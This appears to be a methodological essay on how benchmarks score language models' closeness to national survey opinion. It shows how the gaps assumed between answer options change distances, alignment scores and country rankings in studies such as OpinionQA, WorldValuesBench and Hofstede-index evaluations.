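Benchmark headlines usually report which country a model is closest to. Choosing between two countries requires comparing how far each country's mean is from the model's, and the order of the countries' means is not enough to determine this.

The comparison is simplest when a model always picks an end option. If that is the lowest option, the model's distance from a country's mean is the sum of g(k) × [1 − F(k)], where g(k) is the gap between options k and k + 1 and F(k) is the share of respondents who chose option k or lower. Country A is nearer than country B under every scoring if F(k) is higher for A at every option below the highest. A model that always calls friends "very important" is therefore nearer to Germany than to the United States or China under every scoring, but whether the United States or China comes second depends on the gaps.

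For a model that always answers "rather important", China is nearest under the original codes, at a distance of 0.27, followed by the United States at 0.37 and Germany at 0.57. If the answers are instead scored 1, 2, 12 and 13, the distances are about 0.5 for China, 0.6 for the United States and 0.3 for Germany. Germany moves from farthest to nearest, even though its mean is the lowest of the three under every scoring. When the two outer gaps are equal, this change happens only if the middle gap is more than eight times as wide as each of them.

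Middle answers give no guarantee because, if country B has people on both sides of the model's answer, some choice of gaps between the answer options puts B's mean exactly on that answer. No other country can then be nearer, so a claim that country A is nearer than B cannot hold under every scoring. A claim about distance can still hold under every scoring for a model in the middle if the distributions are in a consistent order. If A dominates the model and B dominates A, A's mean always lies between the other two, so A is nearer to the model than B.

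In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten Chinese and ten American models answer more like people in China or in the United States. They used the World Values Survey's ten-point questions on whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. They averaged each model's 20 replies per question and compared its pattern of high and low ratings with each participant's, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1. They excluded five models from this comparison because they refused to answer some of the questions. The models' ratings were about 0.30 more similar to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants, and a model's country of origin changed this gap by only 0.03.

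Haslett and colleagues first standardised the ratings so that a habit of giving high or low numbers would not affect the result. Standardising doesn't change the relative sizes of the nine gaps between the options. The American advantage is large, which makes it more believable, but its size doesn't show that it would remain if the options were spaced differently. All 19 questions use the same scale, so uneven gaps may not cancel out across questions.

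Corrections for a general tendency to answer high or low can also depend on the spacing between response options. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measures the average absolute difference between models' estimates and survey means over 150 scenarios in each society. It also reports a version that first subtracts each society's overall offset from every difference. Subtracting half a point, for example, removes the same amount of opinion at both ends of the scale only if the options are equally spaced.

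### Squared differences

Squaring the differences never changes which country is nearest on a single question, because the larger difference also has the larger square, but it can change the result when a benchmark adds up several questions. Suppose a model differs from country A by two options on one question and matches it on two others, but differs from country B by one option on all three. The absolute differences add up to 2 for A and 3 for B, so A is nearer. The squares add up to 4 for A and 3 for B, so B is nearer. If the two steps separating the model from A were each half as wide, the squares for A would add up to 1, and A would be nearer again.

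In addition to the assumption that the options are equally spaced, squaring assumes that a miss of two options is four times as bad as a miss of one. It also makes the score more sensitive to the numbers assigned to the options, because doubling the size of a miss quadruples its contribution.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, use squared differences to evaluate CultureSPA, a method for training a model to answer from the perspective of different countries. They reduce each of 18 countries to its most common answer on each of 260 World Values Survey questions, and calculate

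alignment score = 100 × (1 − √(sum of squared differences) ÷ largest possible distance)

Llama 3 8B scored an average of 66.22 when asked to answer as someone from each country. The model then wrote new survey questions, answered them with and without a specified country, and was trained on the answers that changed. Its average rose to 67.29, with the United States score rising by 2.23 points and the China score falling by 0.41. Assuming different gaps between answer options would enlarge some of these changes and shrink others, and the average gain of about one point could be small enough to disappear.

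Comparing countries by their most common answer avoids the problem of a divided country, since one option is always above, below or equal to another. But it ignores all the other answers. On the friends question, Germany and the United States would both get a 1, even though their distributions clearly differ.

The formula also doesn't rescale each question separately. An error spanning the whole scale adds 9 to the sum on a four-option question and 81 on a ten-option question. Ten-option questions can therefore count up to nine times as much, only because they have more options. If the formula used absolute differences instead of squared ones, they could count up to three times as much.

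## Measuring the distance between a model's answers and people's

A divided country and a model that always gives the middle answer can have the same average. Many benchmarks therefore compare the share of answers that each option receives. They usually measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each movement is counted as the share moved times the distance it moves.

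### Moving answers between options

Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose the four options of a question, and a model's shares are 10, 60, 20 and 10 percent. Moving 30 percent of the people's answers from the first option to the second makes the two distributions equal. If neighbouring options are 1 apart, the distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If the same 30 percent had to move from the first option to the fourth, the distance would be 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

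Most distributions differ in more places than this, and there are many ways to move the answers. To find the cheapest, look at each cut, the boundary between two neighbouring options. In the example, 40 percent of the people's answers and 10 percent of the model's lie below the first cut, so at least 30 percent must cross it, whatever happens elsewhere. In general, the share that must cross the cut after option k is the difference between the two cumulative shares there, and each crossing costs the gap g(k). A plan that never moves answers back and forth across the same cut needs no more than this, so

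distance = sum of g(k) × |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

where the sum covers every option except the last. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts.

With the original codes, the Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers is the sum of the absolute differences between their cumulative shares. Without the absolute values, the sum would be the difference between the two means, where differences in opposite directions can cancel. On the importance of friends, the American and Chinese cumulative shares differ by 12.7, 2.1 and 0.5 percentage points, and the first difference runs in the opposite direction to the other two. The means are therefore 0.10 apart, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.15. Between Germany and the United States, no differences cancel, so both measures give 0.20.

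### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues turned this distance into an alignment score for OpinionQA in 2023:

alignment score = average over the questions of [1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options, excluding refusals. With options coded 1 to N, the largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when all people choose one end and the model always chooses the other. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

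The dataset contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored worse than an older model without such training and typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. These models are now obsolete, but the score is still in use. Santurkar and colleagues offered the score as a probe and warned against maximising it, because a model that matches a group perfectly also reproduces the group's prejudices.

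Because the score leaves out refusals, a model that refused nine times out of ten would still score 1 if its other answers were distributed like people's. The omission hardly affected the models of 2023, some of which refused only 1 or 2 percent of the time. It matters more for some current models. When Wightman and colleagues put European Social Survey questions to Claude Opus 4.7, 20.8 percent of its replies were refusals or invalid.

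A hedging reply at the end of the list gets the mean of the other codes, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. The largest possible distance is then 1, but N − 1 is 2, so the score can reach 0 only if the distance is divided by the actual range of the codes.

This rule also gives similar questions different spacings. One Pew question asks whether a decline in religious membership is good or bad for society, and lists "neither good nor bad" third of five. That reply gets code 3, a quarter of the scale away from "somewhat good". Another question asks whether economic conditions are helping or hurting white people, and lists "neither helping nor hurting" last. That reply gets 2.5, a sixth of the scale away from "helping a little". The difference comes from where Pew placed the neutral reply in the list, which doesn't measure how far that reply is from a mild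 one.

### WorldValuesBench and later studies

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used the same distance to test four models on WorldValuesBench. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the area between the two cumulative curves, which is the same as dividing the distance by N − 1. Their test used 36 questions, three from each of twelve topics. They divided the survey's participants by continent, education and urban or rural residence, and sampled five answers per question from each of 46 groups. The models received each sampled participant's country, education and urban or rural residence, and had to predict that person's answer.

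GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75 percent of the questions, Mixtral 8x7B on 72.2 percent, Vicuna 7B on 25 percent and Alpaca 7B on 11.1 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.1 on only 33.3 percent.

The threshold of 0.2 is easy to meet. Zhao and colleagues also scored a baseline that spreads its answers evenly over all the options. In their table, its distance is below 0.2 on 23 of the 36 questions, compared with 27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The baseline's average distance was 0.17 and the model's was 0.14. A threshold can also make the result more sensitive to the spacing between answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance was between 0.17 and 0.23 on eight questions, so fairly small changes in spacing could move some of them across the threshold.

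A recent example comes from Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. They used a single World Values Survey question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. They described 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States to three models, asked each model for an answer 100 times per type, and divided the distances by 9. The averages were:

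| Country of the respondents | Bielik-11B (from Poland) | Gemma3-12B (from the United States) | Qwen3-4B (from China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

The Chinese model was farthest from the Chinese respondents, and none of the models was closest to its own country (Slovakia stands in for Poland, which the survey wave did not cover). For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, Bielik answered 5 about 90 percent of the time, while 37 percent of the real respondents chose 10, and the distance was 0.365.

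Other researchers use the distance to check whether training has brought a model closer to people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the answer shares in OpinionQA. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards on questions kept out of the training data.

### Why the order of the options is not enough

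Researchers often justify the Wasserstein distance by pointing out that survey answers have an order. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models and Asian public opinion, says that the distance "effectively accounts for the ordinal structure" of the options. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Liu, Kaneko and Chu adopt OpinionQA's score for World Values Survey data, reasoning that a comparison should consider the order. Czolgowski and Iyasele call an ordinal scale "well suited" to the distance.

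These justifications are incomplete. The distance uses the order of the options, but calculating it also requires a number for each gap between neighbouring options. Computer scientists who work with ordered categories have said so for years. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the calculation requires a table of distances between the categories, which is "unknown in most cases", and then sets the distance between categories i and j to |i − j|. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), which describes a competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, gives a formula with no term for the gaps and states that it applies when neighbouring categories are 1 apart. Jo likewise explains that each option in OpinionQA has a position that "quantifies distance between options".

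The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answer options only through the distances the researcher chooses between them. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that if every pair of different options is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, which ignores order.

*Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (2026) offers a better defence, using credit ratings and self-reported health as examples. Its distance is the sum of the differences at the cuts, which it calls thresholds, all weighted equally. The distance between two ratings is then the number of thresholds between them. Renumbering the ratings without changing their order doesn't affect the distance, and the method doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are economically equal.

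This reading is consistent, and under it the alignment score is one minus the average difference in cumulative share over all the cuts. But weighting the cuts equally is an extra assumption, since the order of the answers is compatible with any positive weights. The weights also depend on how the survey's designers divided the scale. If they had split "not very important" into two options, that part of the scale would have had another cut and more weight, although nobody's attitude would have changed. Like the definition of closeness by answer codes, this reading justifies the calculation but doesn't show that a model's values are close to people's.

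### How much the spacing can change a score

To compare different scorings, divide the distance by the range of the numbers, which is the sum of all the gaps:

normalised distance = sum of w(k) × |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, with w(k) = g(k) ÷ sum of all gaps

The weights w(k) are positive and add up to 1, so the normalised distance is a weighted average of the differences in cumulative share. With equal gaps, it is their ordinary average. A researcher can bring the distance as close as desired to the difference at any one cut by making the gap there wide enough compared with the others, so the distance can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest differences. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

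Sometimes the spacing between options makes no difference. A question with two options has only one cut, so there is nothing to weight. Spacing also doesn't matter for the divided country, where half the people choose each end of a three-option scale and the model always picks the middle. The difference at each cut is 0.5, so the normalised distance is 0.5 under every scoring.

In other cases, the spacing decides which of two models is closer. Here, model A is the model from the first example and model B is a new one:

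| | Shares of the four options | Cumulative shares at the three cuts | Differences from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | |
| Model A | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0.2 |

Model A differs from people only at the first cut, by 0.3, and model B only at the last, by 0.2. With equal gaps, A's normalised distance is 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.10 and B's is 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.067, so A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.933. If the last gap is twice as wide as each of the other two, A's distance is 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 and B's is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.10, so A scores 0.925 and B scores 0.90. A scores higher than B whenever the last gap is more than one and a half times as wide as the first, regardless of the width of the middle gap.

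If the gaps between adjacent answer options can be any width, A's score can range from 0.70 to 1 and B's from 0.80 to 1. If no gap is more than twice as wide as another, the ranges shrink to 0.85 to 0.94 for A and 0.90 to 0.96 for B. These ranges still overlap, so we still can't tell which model is closer to people's answers.

A score calculated with equal gaps between options also sets a minimum for the score under any other spacing. On a four-option question, a score of 0.90 means that the differences at the three cuts add up to 0.30. No single difference can be larger than 0.30, so the score cannot fall below 0.70 under any spacing. On a ten-option question, a score of 0.90 means that the nine differences add up to 0.90, so the minimum is only 0.10. Scores rarely fall that far, because two distributions that differ at one cut of a long scale usually differ at the neighbouring cuts too.

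Model A is at least as close to people as model B under every scoring if and only if A's difference from people is no larger than B's at every cut. When this condition holds, each term in A's weighted average is no larger than the matching term in B's. If A's difference is larger at even one cut, B becomes the closer model when the scores on either side of that cut are set far enough apart.

The same rule applies when one country is compared with two others. With equal gaps, the American answers about friends are closer to the Chinese answers (0.051) than to the German ones (0.066). At the first cut, however, they are slightly closer to the German answers, so some scorings reverse the order. Those scorings would have to make the gap between "very important" and "rather important" more than five times as wide as each of the others.

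The assumed gaps between answer options also affect tests of whether a prompt makes a model more representative. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) measures a model's distance from World Values Survey answers before and after a change of prompt, and counts a reduction as an improvement. It reports separately how far the answers moved, because they can move a long way without getting closer to people's. If a prompt turned model A's answers into model B's, this method would record an improvement of 0.033 with equal gaps, but a deterioration of 0.025 if the last gap were twice as wide. An improvement is certain only if the new prompt doesn't increase the difference between the model and people at any cut.

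### Scoring one answer against each respondent

Some benchmarks take a single answer from the model and compare it with each respondent's answer. For each person and question, Wightman and colleagues divide the absolute difference between the two answers' codes by the length of the scale and subtract the result from one. They then average over the questions and over the people in a group. Their text describes the divisor as the number of options, but their appendix describes it as the range of the scale, and only the range allows a score of 0. *Mind the Gaps* calls the individual score "ordinal alignment" and describes it as the settled measure for predicting individual respondents.

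If a model puts all its answers on one option, the average distance between its answer and the respondents' answers equals the Wasserstein score, because the only way to match the two distributions is to move every respondent's answer to that option. Everything about cuts and weights therefore applies here too. At a cut below the model's answer, the difference is the share of people below the cut, and at a cut above it, the share of people above.

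This makes it easy to find the best single answer for a group. If the model moves up from option k to the next one, it gets closer by g(k) to everyone above the cut and farther by g(k) from everyone else. The average distance changes by

g(k) × [2F(k) − 1]

which is negative if fewer than half of the people are at or below option k. The gap affects the size of the change but not its direction. Moving up therefore helps until the model reaches the median option, the one chosen by the person in the middle of the group, and hurts after that. The median option gets the best score under every scoring.

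The highest-scoring answer can differ from the most common one. More Americans call friends "very important" (48 percent) than "rather important" (41 percent), but "rather important" is the median option. If the options are treated as equally spaced, a model that always answers "rather important" scores 0.80, compared with 0.79 for one that always answers "very important".

The order of two answers on the same side of the median is also fixed, because every step towards the median raises the score, but the order of answers on opposite sides depends on the gaps between options. In the earlier table, where the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the median is the second option. With equal gaps, a model that always gives the first answer scores 0.67 and one that always gives the third scores 0.60. If the first gap is three times as wide as the others, the scores are 0.56 and 0.60, so the third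 answer does better. The order reverses when the first gap is more than twice as wide as the second.

Comparing groups requires looking at each cut again. For a model that always calls friends "rather important", these are the shares of people on the other side of each cut:

| | First cut: "very important" | Second cut: "not very important" or lower | Third cut: "not at all important" | Score with equal gaps |
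|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.79 |
| United States | 48.2% | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| China | 35.5% | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0.85 |

China has smaller shares than the United States in all three columns, so the model is closer to the Chinese respondents under every scoring. Comparing means could not guarantee this for a model that gives a middle answer. Whether Germany is closer than the United States depends on the scoring, because it requires a middle gap more than about one and a half times as wide as the outer two. Germany is closer than China only if the middle gap is more than four and a half times as wide.

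### Ten models and thirty countries

Wightman and colleagues published the largest recent study of this kind in August 2026. They used European Social Survey interviews from 2023 and 2024 with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The 47 questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. For the main comparison, they left out questions that at least one of the ten models always refused to answer.

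The average scores ranged from 0.581, for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5, to 0.745, for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare groups of people, Wightman and colleagues calculated how far each group's score lay from the population average, and took the mean over the ten models. Sweden had the highest result and Bulgaria the lowest, 0.0896 apart. Muslims and Protestants differed by 0.051, and men and women by 0.0095. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to have similar mixes of age, education, income and other characteristics.

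Wightman and colleagues also checked how much the results depended on chance variation in the models' replies. When they repeatedly resampled the 20 replies to each question, the most frequent reply sometimes changed, and so did the set of questions that every model had answered. The differences between groups of people stayed much the same, but the models' scores moved noticeably. They conclude that a particular score "does not carry much meaning".

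All of these checks kept the options equally spaced. A difference of 0.09 is almost one point on a question with answers from 0 to 10, and about a third of a step on a five-option question. The averages alone don't show whether different spacing would reverse the order of Sweden and Bulgaria. Finding out would require comparing, for each question and model, the shares of Swedes and Bulgarians on the far side of each cut.

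### Middle answers and divided groups

Since the median option always wins, a model can do well by giving middle answers to questions on which people disagree. Wightman and colleagues looked into this in an appendix. They measured how far each respondent's answers lay from the middle of the scale on average, and compared this with the respondent's alignment score. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, people with more extreme answers clearly had lower scores. (The main text names Opus 4.7 instead of 4.6 as one of the two models that favour the midpoint.)

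One check used an imaginary model that always answers at the exact centre of the scale. Because its answers favour neither side, any differences between groups in its scores must come from how extreme each group's answers are. The scores did differ between groups, but the pattern was too different from the main results to explain them.

This check is useful, but it also assumes equal spacing. The 21 questions about personal values have six options, so the centre is 3.5, which no respondent could choose. That value is halfway between the third and fourth options only if the codes are treated as real distances. The midpoint's best-known advantage, that it is never more than half the scale away from any respondent's answer, disappears if the gaps are unequal. For example, if five options are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, the middle option is five sevenths of the scale away from the top one.

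The advantage of the median does not depend on the spacing. Suppose that people are deeply divided on a question with five options:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Score of a model that always gives this answer, with equal gaps | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.50 |

The cumulative shares are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, so the third option is the median and scores best under every spacing. Yet only one person in ten chose it, and seven in ten chose one of the ends. The claim that the middle answer is closest to these people passes the renumbering test, but that doesn't make the answer representative of them.

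Even a model that drew its replies at random from the exact distribution of people's answers would score lower on this kind of measure than one that always chose the midpoint. With equal gaps, the random model scores 0.525 on average against each respondent, because its reply often falls at one end of the scale while the respondent's falls at the other. The midpoint model keeps its advantage under every spacing. If F is the share of respondents on one side of a cut between adjacent answers, the random model's reply and a respondent's fall on different sides with probability 2 × F × (1 − F). For a model that always gives the median answer, the probability is the smaller of F and 1 − F, which never exceeds 2 × F × (1 − F). OpinionQA's method, which compares the two overall distributions, would give the random model a perfect 1 and the midpoint model 0.60.

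Scores computed respondent by respondent are suited to judging how well a single answer predicts individuals, but they can be high for a model whose answers show none of the population's variety. *Mind the Gaps* acknowledges this and notes that researchers often add a separate check on the spread of the answers.

Comparing whole distributions removes this problem, but the shape of a group's answers still affects its score. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. To remove such biases, the researchers presented the options in different orders and averaged the results. The models' answers then tended towards an even spread across the options,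 and every model was closer to that even spread than to the American population. GPT-4 was the closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Such models appear most aligned with the groups whose answers are spread most evenly over the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern again with OpinionQA's questions and alignment score, and with a collection of international questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. The pattern offers another explanation for some of OpinionQA's results. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models without human-feedback training were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that all the models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the same polls, the first four groups had the most evenly spread answers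 within their income, political and religious categories, while widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly spread answers within their marital-status and age categories.

Many newer models concentrate their answers on one or two options, so an even spread is no longer the shape that benefits most. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that two of their models came closest to China because 52 percent of Chinese respondents chose 1 for the importance of God, which a model with concentrated answers can match closely. But this helps only a model whose answers are concentrated near 1. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8, even for Chinese people, and had the largest distance. The explanation also fits Gemma poorly. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every type of person, but the Chinese average is 2.8, and the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between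 the means. A model that always answered 7 would be at least 0.47 away from the Chinese respondents as a whole, more than twice the 0.199 in their table, so Gemma must have given much lower answers for many Chinese profiles.

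## Combining many questions into a score, an index or a map

Researchers usually build a benchmark by combining the answers to ten, forty or more than a hundred questions into one score, a few indices or a point on a map. They have to decide how much a step on one question counts relative to a step on another, as well as how to space the answers within each question.

### Averaging over questions

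OpinionQA's alignment score and most of its successors divide the distance on each question by that question's range and then take the plain average. This treats all full ranges as equal, so the distance from "very important" to "not at all important" on a four-option question about friends counts as much as the distance from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" on a ten-point question about euthanasia. One step on the first question counts as much as three on the second. CultureSPA's formula leaves the codes as they are and so assumes that a step is the same size on every question, but the surveys support neither assumption.

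Giving every question the same range is easier to defend as a voting rule that gives each question one vote, but in practice some questions count more than others. If a model puts 10 percent of its answers on the wrong side of a yes-or-no question, the distance is 0.10. If it puts 10 percent of its answers one option too high on a four-option question, the distance is only 0.033. Yes-or-no questions, where the spacing between options doesn't matter, can therefore have a large influence on the average.

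### A test for the worst case

Suppose for now that the ranges really are equal. On one question, a model's normalised distance is a weighted average over the cuts, so model A's distance minus model B's is one too. With a suitable choice of gaps, it comes as close as one likes to its largest term, which it can never exceed. Each question has its own gaps, so the least favourable spacing for A can occur on every question at once. The worst case for A is therefore

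sum over questions of the largest value, at any cut, of [A's difference from people − B's difference from people]

Model A is at least as close to people as model B under every spacing if and only if this sum is zero or less. Here is an example with two four-option questions:

| | A's differences from people | B's differences from people | A minus B | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 |
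| Question 2 | 0.2, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | | −0.1 |

The sum is negative, so A wins under every spacing. On question 2 alone, B would win if the first gap were wider than the second, but A's lead on question 1 is always large enough to offset B's lead. With equal gaps, A's average score is 0.117 higher than B's, and the difference stays above 0.05 under every spacing.

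This guarantee depends on the questions having equal ranges. If question 2's full range counted more than twice as much as question 1's, some spacings would put B ahead. A is sure to stay ahead under any ranges and spacings only if it is at least as close as B at every cut of every question, which hardly ever happens with a hundred questions.

The test is easier to pass if all the questions offer the same options and the researcher assumes that the spacing between options is the same for each question. The researcher can then add the differences across questions at each cut and look for the largest sum. In the example, the sums are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, so A's average lead is at least 0.10. Limiting how unequal the gaps can be also makes the test easier to pass. If no gap on a question is more than twice as wide as another on that question, A's average lead is at least 0.0975, even if the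 spacing differs between the two questions.

The unrestricted test allows the least favourable spacing on every question at once. With many questions, this makes it so strict that failing it means little by itself.

### Ranking 66 countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses the plain average to rank countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to give a percentage for every option, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The scores therefore show how well a model estimates people's answers, and these estimates may differ from the answers it would give for itself.

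GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.8972) and Chile (0.8948), and lowest for Egypt (0.7855) and Myanmar (0.7881).

The same test applies here, with two countries in place of two models. It requires the cumulative shares for each question, but the averages already give a sense of scale. The American lead over Chile is 0.0024 per question, or about 0.35 over all 144 questions. In the earlier one-question example, doubling a single gap shifted the comparison between the models by 0.058. Shifts of that size in Chile's favour on six questions would be about enough to put Chile first. The American lead over Egypt adds up to about 16, and about half of it would remain even if all 144 questions shifted by 0.058 in Egypt's favour. The choice of codes could therefore easily determine which country comes first, but it would have to distort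 the comparison much more to erase the gap between the top and the bottom of the list.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu also calculated a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores both the order of the options and the gaps between them. Its correlation with the alignment score was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the broad pattern doesn't come from assuming equal spacing. It doesn't confirm the order of countries ranked close together, because many pairs could swap places even with a correlation of 0.9.

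Two further steps in the study depend on small differences. To find which period's opinions the models match best, the researchers kept only countries where the model's score was within 0.02 of the average human distribution's score. Different gaps between response options could change which countries qualify. They also report that prompting in a country's own language was effective in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. When they told GPT-5 to answer as a German, changing from English to German raised its score from 0.9129 to 0.9130. Counting improvements gives this change the same weight as DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0.817 to 0.850 for China.

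### Hofstede's indices

Some researchers combine the questions into indices that social scientists had already designed for comparing countries. The best known come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures along dimensions such as individualism and power distance, the extent to which people accept that power is unequal. The current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions on values, each with five options, and yields six indices. The formula for power distance is

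power distance = 35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

where m7 is the mean answer code for question 7, and so on. C is a constant that the researcher chooses, for instance to bring the scores into the range from 0 to 100.

The formula subtracts the mean code of one question from that of another. Questions 7 and 2 of Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) ask how important it would be, in an ideal job, to be consulted by one's boss and to have a boss one can respect. Answers run from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 asks how far respondents agree that organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. The second bracket therefore subtracts a degree of disagreement from a frequency, as if the step from "seldom" to "sometimes" were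 as large as the step from "agree" to "undecided".

Suppose everyone in one country answers 1 on respect and 2 on consultation, while everyone in another answers 3 and 4. The first bracket is 1 for both countries and adds 35 points to each index. In the first country, those points represent the step from "of utmost importance" to "very important", and in the second, the step from "of moderate importance" to "of little importance". If these steps differ in size, one country should score higher, but we can't tell which from the codes. The order of two countries is certain if one has higher codes throughout on questions 7 and 20 and lower codes throughout on 2 and 23, because all four terms then raise its index relative to the other's.

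The weights are also large for a model that gives one answer per question. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes them as scaling factors that turn the answers into an index from 0 to 100. That works for national averages, which stay well away from the ends of the scale. Before the constant is added, though, the formula can give anything from −240 to 240, and changing the answer to question 7 by one option moves a model's score by 35 points. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists two published scores for Saudi Arabia, 95 and 72, against 40 for the United States. If the Saudi score is 72, the gap between the two countries is 32 points, which is smaller than the effect of that one-option change.

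Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared ranks instead of scores. They put the 24 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with five random seeds each, and told the models to answer as someone from the United States, China or an Arab country. They checked whether the three regions ranked in the same order as in Hofstede's data. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every pair of regions is in Hofstede's order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Averaged over the six indices, it was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2.

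Masoud and colleagues used ranks partly because they didn't have Hofstede's constants, which don't affect the order. Ranks also ignore how far apart the index scores are. But they ranked the regions only after averaging and subtracting the answer codes, so spacing the codes differently could still change the order. With three regions there are only three pairs, and reversing one of them lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.33.

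Distances between index scores require more assumptions. *CulFiT* (2025), which describes a method for training models on cultural knowledge, squares the differences between a model's six index scores and Hofstede's, adds them up and takes the square root. This distance depends on the constant in each index formula, because a wrong constant shifts every model's score on that index. It also depends on the weights. On the uncertainty avoidance index, a one-step error counts for 40 points on question 18 and 25 points on question 21, so after squaring, the first can count about two and a half times as much. The published formulas also differ. For masculinity, *CulFiT* and Masoud and colleagues multiply the second bracket by 25, while *Calibrated to Whom?* multiplies it by 35. *Calibrated to Whom?* uses only differences between two profiles and ratios of those differences, so its constants cancel.

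Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Hofstede's questionnaire on a larger scale in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They chose 20 countries and their main languages, and prompted the models for every country in all 20 languages. They wanted to find which models align best across cultures and which countries the models match best. That requires one number for each model and country, and any rank or distance calculated from the index scores depends on the spacing of the answer codes.

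Uneven gaps between answer options may not cancel out, even in a long questionnaire. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the mean answers to 10 of the 24 questions varied by less than 1.05 codes across all combinations of model and culture. One or two questions produced most of the differences on each index, so the spacing of the answer options for those questions largely determines the result.

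### Subtracting a person's average rating

The 21 portraits in the European Social Survey come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is about how people prioritise values. Some people rate nearly every portrait as similar to themselves, and others hardly any. Researchers who follow Schwartz's instructions therefore subtract each person's mean rating over all the portraits from that person's score for each value. The resulting centred score shows, for example, whether someone rates the security portraits as more or less like them than the other portraits.

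Centring removes a general habit of giving high or low ratings only if the steps are equally large at both ends of the scale. In a simplified example with two values, Anna rates security 1 ("very much like me") and achievement 2, while Ben rates them 3 and 5. Their means are 1.5 and 4, so their centred scores for security are −0.5 and −1. Lower numbers mean greater similarity, so security seems to be a higher priority for Ben. If the six options were numbered 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the same answers would give centred scores of −1.5 and −1, and security would be a higher priority for Anna.

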